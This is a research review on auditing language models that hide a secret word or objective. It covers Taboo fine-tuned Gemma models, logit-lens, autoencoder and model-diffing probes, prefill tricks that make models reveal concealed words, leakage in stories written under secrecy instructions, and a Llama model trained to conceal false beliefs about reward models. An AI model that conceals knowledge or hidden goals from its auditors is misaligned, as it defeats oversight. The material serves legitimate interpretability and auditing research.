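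Two mathematical analyses explain which words the averaging should favour. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens gives more weight to directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. If a direction makes "lantern" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the others, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses it even though it matters in every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the readout mainly reflects a few concepts and outputs a short distance ahead, and proposes a modified lens that recovers correct intermediate concepts more often. With the original lens, a secret word that the model will use only after a long text could score lower than one it is about to write, even if attention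 can still retrieve both.

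## Finding a word that a model was trained to hide

In the copying and lens experiments, the researcher nearly always knew the word in advance and asked whether the model represented it. An auditor who suspects a model is hiding a word has to score every token in the vocabulary and hope the right one ranks near the top.

Searching the whole vocabulary for the hidden word takes a much stronger signal than testing a single word chosen in advance. Many of the studies on hidden words use Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with a 3,584-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In that model, a word would need a cosine of about 0.075 with the residual vector to rank first among that many random directions. It would need a higher cosine to outrank real tokens, because the residual vector tends to line up with the next token, likely alternatives to it and other words on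 the same topic.

### Twenty models and twenty words

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built a test for this problem by fine-tuning 20 Taboo models from Gemma 2 9B, each with its own one-token secret word. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which reuses the models, lists the words, including "ship", "moon", "salt" and "clock". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints while a user asks for more or makes guesses that are always wrong. The researchers checked that no conversation contained the word. The prompts don't contain it either, so the model has to infer it during training from what the hints have in common.

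The researchers asked each model for a hint in ten ways and generated the replies with greedy decoding. They applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42 to every token of the reply, which gave a probability for each vocabulary token at each position, and averaged each vocabulary token's probability over the reply. They then excluded every token that the model had written, since none of those could be the secret, and took the one or five tokens with the highest averages as guesses. They chose layer 32 because secret words often appeared there, so the choice may have inflated the results a little.

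Averaging probabilities favours words that have a high probability at a few tokens. Suppose that in a 40-token reply "smile" has a probability of 0.5 at two tokens and almost none elsewhere, while "face" has 0.02 throughout. "Smile" has the higher average, about 0.025. Averaging logits or cosines would probably favour "face", because these scores haven't passed through the softmax, whose exponential makes a few high scores count for much more than many moderate ones. Averaging probabilities suits Taboo models because their secret words tended to peak at tokens such as "a" and "the", where the word could come next.

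| Method | Guesses per reply | Models with at least one hit in ten prompts | Replies with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 1 | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 5 | 55% | 35% |
| Another model reading the hints | 1 | 95% | 54.5% |
| Asking for the word | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Five guesses on each of ten prompts allow up to 50 different words. The secret words came from a list of 1,000 common nouns, and 50 random picks from it would include the right one 5 per cent of the time, so 75 per cent is far better than chance. But the other model had only one guess per reply, so its 95 per cent should be compared with the logit lens's 35 per cent.

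The figures for sparse autoencoders may somewhat overstate how well the method would work in an audit. Before scoring, Cywiński and colleagues identified by hand which feature corresponded to each secret word, and they accepted several features for "dance". An auditor who doesn't know the word couldn't do this and would have to interpret the strongest features instead.

The models usually kept the word secret when users asked for it, but revealed it more often when the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer. When the reply started with a phrase such as "My secret word is", 15 per cent of the models revealed the word if no game had taken place, and 70 per cent did after three rounds of hints.

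### The hints contain the secret

The other model's success shows that the secret is easy to recover from the text alone. A Taboo model's text depends on its secret word, whereas in the copying experiments the sentence about the painting is the same whatever the word is. For example, the "moon" model described itself as a traveller in the night sky with borrowed light, which a reader can solve without access to the residual stream. The paper's main text names Gemma 3 12B as the guesser but its appendix names Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear how capable a model needs to be to guess the word.

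Cywiński and colleagues play down how generally this method would work, because a model that was actively concealing an objective might not leave such helpful hints. That is reasonable, but the hints may also have raised the logit-lens scores, since a model that has just written about borrowed light in the night sky is likely to represent "moon" even if it has no secret. Running the original Gemma model on the same hints would help show how much they contributed, but the paper reports no such control.

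### Three kinds of secret

Later in 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, much the same team, addressed this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained new Taboo models with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "flag", and added two other kinds of secret. One set of Gemma 2 9B models learned to answer as though the user were a woman, or in other cases a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow a second instruction in each prompt, such as one to reply in the style of a telegram. This instruction was in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and the model refused to decode it.

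A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one prompt and reply, along with the output of one interpretability method, and had to guess the secret. For the Taboo models, the auditor received the 100 top-scoring tokens, so the secret word didn't have to rank first.

Besides using the logit lens, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between residual vectors and *token embeddings*, the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens. They also gave the auditor the strongest features of a sparse autoencoder, either as written descriptions or as the tokens closest to each feature. The table shows the auditor's success on ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint. For the encoded instruction, the figure is a similarity rating for the best of five guesses. Guessing would score 50 for gender.

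| What the auditor saw | Taboo word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Also logit-lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Also tokens by embedding cosine | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Also feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| Also feature tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

No method was best for every secret. For the Taboo word, the three methods that supply tokens did equally well within the margin of error. The embedding cosine did best on the encoded instruction, where the logit lens lowered the auditor's score. Descriptions of features did best on gender, perhaps because gender is a broad attribute that no single token captures.

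For the Taboo models, the researchers took the residual vectors from the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, before the first word of the reply. At that point the model has seen only a request such as "Clue me in" and hasn't written any hints for attention to draw on. *Retrieval is Enough* reads Taboo models at the same point, on the grounds that this is where the model commits to a hinting strategy. In one example from a "gold" model, "gold" topped the logit-lens list, which also included the word in several other languages and a number of apologies.

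The researchers also ran the control that the earlier study lacked, extracting the tokens from the original Gemma model instead of the fine-tuned one. The auditor's success on the Taboo word fell to 19.4 per cent with the logit lens and 29.9 per cent with the cosine, both below the 42.1 per cent it achieved from the conversation alone. The useful tokens therefore depended on the fine-tuning. But the auditor always saw the hints too, so the 85 per cent success rate came from the tokens and the text together. The auditor was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a more capable one might gain less from the tokens because it would guess more words from the hints.

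*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides separate evidence that Taboo models represent the secret word before they write any hint. It turned residual vectors from 12 Taboo models into English descriptions and checked how often these mentioned the secret. In one model, the descriptions mentioned it at 21 per cent of the tokens in the user's message and 15 per cent of those in the reply. They mentioned another Taboo model's word at most 1.9 per cent of the time. The secret appeared in the text of only 3 of 384 conversations, so the descriptions could rarely have taken it from the text.

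### When the model refuses

The results are very different when the prompt demands the secret outright, for example by claiming that the game is over. The auditor then guessed the Taboo word in 1.1 per cent of trials from the conversation alone, 4.1 per cent with logit-lens tokens and 2.8 per cent with the embedding cosine. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the word, so there is often nothing to read out. Failing to read out a word when the model refuses is therefore poor evidence that it has no secret.

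In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Taboo models trained to follow a strict policy refused much more often than models trained to keep playing, especially in response to direct demands for the word, so an auditor would do better to ask for a hint.

On the other two secrets, the strongest methods used only the model's text, not its internal states. The researchers wrote the start of the assistant's answer, or had the model write the user's next message, such as a guess at the secret. The second technique is based on the idea that the model has learned secrecy only for the assistant's turns. It scored 96.8 on the encoded instruction, compared with 52.2 for the embedding cosine, the best internal method on the same prompts. On gender, it scored 97.7, compared with 87.0 for feature descriptions, again the best internal method on the same prompts.

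On the Taboo word, it scored only 7.2. When the researchers began the models' answers with a promise to state the word, the models rarely refused but often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Asking for the word in another language didn't help by itself, but it worked very well when the researchers also began the answer this way. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had suppressed the English token "gold" in the output while leaving the concept, and its names in other languages, available.

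### Embedding directions and unembedding directions

The embedding cosine is close to the score defined at the start, but it uses the input matrix instead of the output matrix. Let $e_w$ be the row for token $w$ in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and $r_w$ its row in the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Many models have *tied weights*, which means that they use one matrix for both purposes:

$$W_E = W_U \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_w = r_w \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos(h, e_w) = \cos(h, r_w)$$

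The Gemma 2 models have tied weights, so the embedding cosine is the cosine with the raw unembedding row. It can still rank tokens differently from the logit lens, which also depends on the normalisation gain and the row lengths. The gender results suggest that this difference can matter, since the embedding cosine did much worse than the logit lens there and often ranked female words above male ones for the model trained to assume a man.

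Llama 3.3 70B has separate matrices for input and output tokens, so each token has two directions. The input direction represents a token the model has just read, and the output direction represents a token it is about to write. This may explain why the embedding cosine did so much better than the logit lens on the encoded instruction. The word "demonstrate" had a strong signal at the token that completed its Base64 code. The model seems to store the decoded word somewhat as if it had been in the prompt, and it doesn't have to prepare that word as its next output.

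Anyone reporting a score from a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices should therefore state which one they used. Of the three settings, only the Gemma ones provide evidence about the unembedding row. In the Taboo setting, ranking the vocabulary by cosine similarity with the residual stream worked as well as the logit lens, at least for an auditor that could look through 100 candidates.

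### "Photos" and "selfies", but no "smile"

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. In August 2026, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, proposed doing this with the output logits alone. Both models process the same ordinary web text, and for each vocabulary token $v$ and context $x$ the researcher computes

$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - z_v^{\text{original}}(x)$$

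In each context, the method selects the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were selected. The researchers recommend using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, with $K = 100$.

For a Taboo model trained to hide the word "smile", "photographers" and "selfies" were each selected in 51.8 per cent of contexts and "photos" in 32.7 per cent. A random token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would be among the top 100 in less than 0.1 per cent of contexts. "Emojis" also ranked high, but "smile" was not in the top 20. Most of the other top tokens were short words with a dash attached, such as "—you", which may reflect the style of the training conversations.

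The training objective explains how the word itself can go missing. Fine-tuning reduces $L = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next in the training text. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Suppose that at some point in a hint, the model gives "smile" a probability of 0.30 and "selfies" 0.02, and the text continues with "selfies". The slope is +0.30 for "smile" and −0.98 for "selfies", so training lowers the logit of "smile" and raises that of "selfies". The secret is never the correct token in any training conversation, so the direct pressure on its logit is always downward, and strongest where the word would fit best. Words that appear in the hints get pushed up.

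Training puts no such pressure on the middle layers. To produce good hints, the model must represent the concept of a smile somewhere, and it only has to keep the token out of the final logits. This fits the earlier logit-lens results, in which a "smile" model gave the word a high probability at about layers 30 to 37 but never wrote it. The final-layer cosine with the unembedding row could therefore be lower in a Taboo model than in the original, even though the Taboo model uses the word internally all the time. Kocher and colleagues rank only increases, so they would miss a word that fine-tuning had pushed down. Ranking the largest decreases might reveal it.

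Comparing residual vectors instead of outputs avoids the last step, where the secret word is suppressed. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked for groups that existed only after fine-tuning. In 19 of 21 Taboo models, these new groups decoded to tokens related to the secret word. Rumbelow judged by inspection whether the tokens were related, already knowing the word. Seeing that "selfies" relates to "smile" is easier than guessing the secret word from "selfies" alone.

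### Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces

In *Diff Mining*, fine-tuning had raised "photos" in about a third of contexts, even though the web text had nothing to do with a guessing game. The model is very unlikely to have been preparing a hint each time. Fine-tuning seems to have biased it towards photographs and smiling whatever the input.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such shifts in 33 fine-tuned models, including six Taboo models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their residual vectors at each of the first five tokens. When they decoded this average difference into tokens, many were relevant to the subject of the training, and adding it to the residual stream made the model write text that resembled its training data.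 An automated investigator with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about gold, a fixed shift towards gold helps on all of them, and no example penalises it in other contexts. In support of this, they found that removing the shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text.

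Comparing a Taboo model's scores before and after fine-tuning is therefore not enough. Suppose "gold" scores 0.02 in the original model and 0.09 in the Taboo model when someone asks for a hint. If it also scores 0.08 while the Taboo model is translating a recipe, nearly all the increase comes from a fixed shift, and only 0.01 is specific to the game. An auditor can still use the fixed shift to learn what the training was about. But the shift doesn't show that the model retrieves the word when the game requires it, and it would be much weaker in a model whose secret was a small part of long and varied training.

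Activation differences may also show an auditor that a model was trained to play a game with a secret word, without revealing the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) searched English descriptions of these differences for phrases such as "secret word", "hint" and "guessing game", and found this kind of vocabulary for every Taboo version of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

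When unrelated text is mixed into the training data, training penalizes a fixed shift because it harms the model's predictions on that text. Minder and colleagues found that this mostly removed the bias, though some models then learned the intended material less well. The May 2025 Taboo models were trained without such a mixture, so their secrets may have been unusually easy to read. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related conversation. The paper reports that internal methods were unrealistically effective on the Taboo models in an earlier draft, which lacked the added chat.

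The models learned their words despite the added chat. When asked to hint at any word they liked, they hinted at the trained word about as clearly as an ordinary Gemma model that had the word in its prompt. The figures of 84 to 85 per cent on requests for hints and 3 to 4 per cent on direct demands come from these models. The secret remained readable after the researchers had taken steps against a fixed shift, but mainly when the model was about to use it. This fits the idea that the remaining signal came from the model retrieving the word, although the models still had only one round of fine-tuning and a very simple secret.

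A more sensitive method can also detect a weaker trace. Kocher and colleagues tested models trained on false facts about baking cakes, with up to twice as much ordinary text mixed in. At every ratio, their logit differences revealed more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method. Adding more ordinary text often raised pornographic tokens as well, which an auditor might mistake for part of the secret.

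A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what the scoring models used in AI training prefer. Its developers had trained it further to hide these beliefs. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish and other multilingual text produced colour words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish. These tokens only suggest where to look, because an auditor could not tell from "chocolate" alone that the model believes recipes score better when they contain chocolate.

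## Does the text itself give the word away?

A reader can often guess a Taboo model's word from its hints. The copying experiments avoid this problem by asking the model to copy a sentence unrelated to the word, but this only works if the model copies the sentence exactly. It often doesn't, and when a model writes freely, its secret word can influence what it writes about.

### Copies that change

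In the replication that let Gemma 3 27B write its own copies, the model altered the sentence in 712 of 2,500 trials when told to think about a word, and in 4 of 2,500 when told not to. Since the researcher used greedy decoding, these altered copies failed even the weakest standard of "unchanged". In 31 of them, the only difference was typographic, such as a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. In most of the others, the model added the word to the sentence. For example, when told to think about dust, it added dust to "The antique vase was carefully wrapped in bubble wrap".

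The four changes under "don't think" were in the opposite direction. The original sentence already mentioned the forbidden thing, or something made of it, and the model replaced the mention with a paraphrase. When the word was "plastic", "bubble wrap" became "cushioning air pockets". When it was "bread", a sentence about fresh bread in the oven became one about "warm material" in a "heated compartment". A reader who saw only the copy might well suspect that the model was avoiding something.

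The researcher excluded all 716 altered pairs of word and sentence, which left 1,784. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the model is most likely to write a word that it represents strongly. Suppose the instruction raises the word's score by 0.03 in exact copies and by 0.06 in altered ones, even before the model departs from the sentence. The average over all pairs would then be about 0.039, but the researcher would report 0.03.

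Keeping the altered copies would cause the opposite error. Once the model has written "dust", the word's score can rise for that reason alone. It is better to score each copy only up to the token where it first differs from the sentence, since the text is the same in all conditions until then.

We can't tell from the pairs left after the exclusion how often Gemma holds a word without changing the text, because the researcher selected those pairs for their unchanged text. For that we need the full set, in which Gemma copied the sentence exactly in about 72 per cent of "think" trials.

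### The weak final token

In the replication on 14 open-weight models, which used prefilled responses, the researchers calculated the probability that each model would have written the sentence without the prefill. This probability was high for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 under both instructions, but lower for the Tulu 3 models, mainly because they would often have begun with a quotation mark.

These figures leave out the last token. Under "think", all the models predicted it poorly, often giving a higher probability to a comma or a similar token that would continue the sentence. One poorly predicted token can greatly lower the probability of the whole sentence. If a model gives each of the first nine tokens of a sentence a probability of 0.99 and the tenth a probability of 0.5, it has a 91 per cent chance of writing the first nine correctly but only a 46 per cent chance of writing all ten.

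The end of the sentence is also an easy place to add the secret word, because "wrapped in bubble wrap" can continue with a comma and a phrase about dust. If most of Gemma's altered copies differed from the original sentence there, the two replications would agree.

How clearly the prompt asks for an exact copy may matter too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* described trying a similar task on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model broke off at the word "wooden" and listed sea creatures. The commenter then asked for a verbatim copy, and the Jacobian lens still showed ocean-related words at several tokens before "wooden". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a stricter instruction can keep a word out of the text without removing it from the residual stream.

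### Stories about a word the model must not reveal

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (May 2026) tested models with far more freedom. They put a secret word in a model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and told the model not to mention the word or hint at it. The model then wrote a story of five to eight paragraphs. No story contained the word, but some were plainly about it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

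To measure the leakage, Holtzman and West showed a guesser two stories written with different secret words, gave it one of the words and asked which story it belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time. In a harder test, the guesser saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the exact word. The guesser was normally the same model that wrote the stories. The 15 secret words included objects such as "violin", abstract concepts such as "patience" and neutral words such as "invoice".

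The first three columns of figures show how often the guesser matched the word to the right story, in per cent.

| Model | Secret in system prompt | Secret in user's message | Told to avoid all associations | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 88.6 | 26.7 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 79.5 | 25.0 | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 93.6 | 47.5 | 13 of 30 |
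| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 86.9 | 26.0 | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | not reported | 30.3 | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | not reported | 21.0 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 55.5 | 8.8 | 1 of 30 |

The copying experiments also put the word in the user's message, and the models leaked more when it was there.

Several controls support the main result. Some models preferred whichever story came first, so Holtzman and West showed each pair in both orders. They also had models read each other's stories. Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87 per cent of the time, better than DeepSeek did, so the guesser doesn't need to share the writer's habits. Most guessers did about as well when the other story had no secret word. The four leakiest models scored between 60 and 70 per cent with 15 randomly sampled nouns, and between 63 and 78 per cent with 15 words of their own choosing.

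The evidence is weaker than the significance tests imply, because they treat trials that share a story as independent. Each model's 420 trials come from only 15 stories, which form 105 pairs, each shown in two orders with either word as the target. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 0 per cent for "bracket" to 100 per cent for "entropy". If accuracy has a standard deviation of 40 points across words, the standard error over 15 words is about 10 points, so 42 per cent is not clearly below chance.

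Holtzman and West interpret GPT-5.4's low score as an inverted signal, in which the secret shapes the story but the guesser picks the wrong answer. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.4 scored below 50 per cent with all three sets of words, but DeepSeek scored exactly 50 per cent on the same stories. The leakage in the other models is better established because it appeared in several models and with different words.

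Leakage also increased with size in two model families. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while the 70-billion model scored 84 per cent. Gemma 3 scored 59 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent with 12 and 27 billion. But if each model read its own stories, as in the main experiment, a small model could have scored poorly because it was bad at guessing the word, even if its stories leaked it. Using one strong model to guess from the stories of every size would settle whether smaller models leak less.

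### Attempts to stop the leak

Telling the model to keep the word secret helped, but not enough. Without that instruction, four of the five main models scored between 97 and 100 per cent. With it, scores fell by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99 to 42 per cent for GPT-5.4. Opus scored 78 per cent either way.

Under a stronger instruction, models had to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. Guessers then did much worse than chance for every model except DeepSeek, because the models wrote about things too far removed from the word. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. The instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, with guessers succeeding in 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 of 210 before.

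A score far below 50 per cent still carries information, since reversing every answer would give a high score. But an outsider would need to know which instruction the model had received. When Holtzman and West told guessers to look for conspicuous absences, only Opus and Grok scored above chance.

Sonnet's stories show how avoidance can reveal a word. Under the stronger instruction, 10 or 11 of its 15 stories took place in a lighthouse, including those where the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Nobody could infer the secret from the hospital story alone, but a reader with all 15 stories could notice that it lacked a lighthouse.

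The last remedy was a *decoy*, a second word for the model to focus on instead. In Llama, accuracy for the real secret fell to 51 per cent, while the decoy leaked at 71 per cent. In DeepSeek and Opus, the decoy reduced the leak of the real secret but didn't eliminate it, and in Sonnet it hardly helped.

Guessers named the real secret in 12 of 75 decoy trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that the model writes towards one concept at a time. The evidence is weak, because even if the two outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no trial with both.

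### Why a fixed sentence leaves no room for the secret

A text can't reveal more about a secret than its own variability allows. If $S$ is the secret and $T$ the text,

$$I(S;T) \le H(T)$$

where $I(S;T)$ is the mutual information, the average amount that the text reveals about the secret, and $H(T)$ is the entropy of the text. If a model writes the same sentence whatever its secret is, $H(T)$ is zero and the text reveals nothing. A story has much more room. Identifying one of 15 equally likely words takes $\ln 15$, or 2.7 nats, while a 600-token story with an average entropy of only 0.1 nats per token has 60.

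The formula shows only that a story could reveal the word, but even a weak influence adds up over many choices. Suppose a story involves 60 independent choices between two equally good options, such as a music shop or an office, and the secret raises the chance of one option in each choice from 50 to 65 per cent. Each choice then provides about 0.046 nats of evidence on average, and all 60 provide about 2.7 nats. That changes the odds by a factor of about 15, even though no single choice looks suspicious.

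Holtzman and West offer a similar explanation. They suggest that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that the word can then determine which option the model picks when it would otherwise be equally likely to pick any of them. They didn't measure attention or any other internal state, so this remains a hypothesis.

Their experiment with short jokes comes closest to the copying task. Accuracy was between 46 and 55 per cent because the models had only a few stock jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four.

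Holtzman and West conclude that short jokes are safe, but Opus's jokes may still have revealed that it had a secret. When the prompt contained no secret, Opus told the library joke all 15 times. It told the joke about atoms only when the prompt contained one. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The one without a secret told Opus that it was a creative writer, and that alone could explain the change of joke.

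Whether a text leaks the secret word depends on more than its length. Five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama's essays clearly leaked the word. For example, Llama wrote about live music when its secret word was "violin". Holtzman and West suggest that an essay's rigid structure limits how much the word can influence the text.

### A secret that the model never chose

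In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the word. In a game such as hangman, the model has to choose the word itself, and it may say it has chosen one when it hasn't.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, first released in January 2026. A language model hosted the game while a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they took five words that fitted the letters revealed so far, including the word the model had named in the first copy, and asked whether each was the secret. To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had named and no to the other four.

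The researchers ran 50 games with each of four open-weight models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3. They discarded the models' private reasoning after every turn, as chat services often do. Only 2 to 12 per cent of the games passed. Some models answered yes to several words, while others answered no to all of them. Four existing memory systems did no better than 14 per cent, because they stored what had appeared in the conversation, which did not include the secret word.

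When the models kept all their private reasoning, they passed 82 to 98 per cent of games. They also did well with a short private note, which the software updated after every turn and inserted into the next prompt. With the best version of this method, they passed 76 to 100 per cent. So the models could keep a secret once they had written it somewhere they could read it later.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model without private memory can't play properly. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "lamp" and "tree", and the player guesses the letter A. The correct answer is yes for "lamp" and no for "tree". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so its probability of answering yes must also be the same. It therefore can't be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

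The proof assumes that either word could be the secret in the same conversation. It doesn't apply to a model that always uses the same word, such as "lamp", as a Taboo model does, because that model can get the right answer from its weights every time. The limit applies when a model is supposed to choose the word afresh, so that the secret can differ between runs of the same conversation.

Commercial chatbots had the same problem when the researchers tried them in November 2025. Gemini 3 first chose "GALAXY", according to the summary of its reasoning. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini said no, because by then it was reasoning as if the word were "JUNGLE".

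Shkolnikov (2026) makes the same point in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The transcript up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so each model's internal states were too. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

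This also explains an earlier result. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret number or object and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation what it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns in the number game and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal belief, but they only questioned the model and did not measure its hidden states. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the prompt stated no choice and almost none when it did, so the models may have had no initial belief.

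### What this means for probing

A low cosine score may mean that there is no secret to find. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose a word, has it copy a sentence, and then asks for the word. The model answers "lantern", but "lantern" scored at baseline throughout the copy. The probe may still have worked, because the model may have chosen "lantern" only when it had to answer. The researcher could test the probe by stating a word in the prompt and repeating the measurement. If that word scores above baseline, the probe can detect a held word under these conditions.

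The score also can't predict a choice that the model makes only when its answer is sampled. If two runs have the same transcript before the answer, their residual vectors and cosine scores at that point are the same, even if the model outputs "lantern" in one run and "violin" in the other. A raised score for "lantern" before the answer would show that the model is more likely to output that word, but not that the choice is already fixed.

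Models can still represent some decisions before they state them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. The prompt can largely determine whether a tool would be useful, whereas a list of ten numbers gives the model no reason to choose one over another. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models that had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. A direction in the residual stream showed very clearly which document the model would follow, but mostly just before it answered. Probes applied earlier were much weaker in the Qwen model.

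Even a successful early probe needs careful interpretation. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may predict a choice from information already in the prompt, whether or not the model has used that information to choose.

### Reading the text and reading the residual stream

If the copy is exact, only someone reading the residual stream might find the word. The same applies to other fixed outputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the Jacobian lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer and which nobody could have recovered from the five numbers.

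When the text is a story, reading it has practical advantages over reading the residual stream. It doesn't require the model's weights or a direction for each word, so it works on commercial models whose internal states are hidden. It can also detect an influence spread over hundreds of small choices, which might be hard to see at any single token. But the text doesn't show where a theme came from, so a reader of one of Sonnet's many lighthouse stories would probably guess "lighthouse" when the secret was "violin".

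A residual-stream score for a story has a related problem. "Violin" may score high only because the story mentions strings and a bow. Scoring the finished story with and without the secret in the prompt would show what information the residual stream contains beyond the text.

Holtzman and West didn't run this test. They used all their models through an online service and measured only text. The studies of hangman and secret numbers didn't read the secret from the residual stream either. The closest study is *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), which looked at the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B in a game called The Chameleon. In this game, all players but one know an assigned secret word, and they must show that they know it without revealing it to the player who doesn't.

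The researchers found a direction in the middle layers that reflected how much the model's response revealed, and they steered the model along it. This direction represents how openly the model is playing, whatever the secret word is. An auditor might use it to notice that a model is giving guarded responses, but couldn't use it to identify the hidden word.
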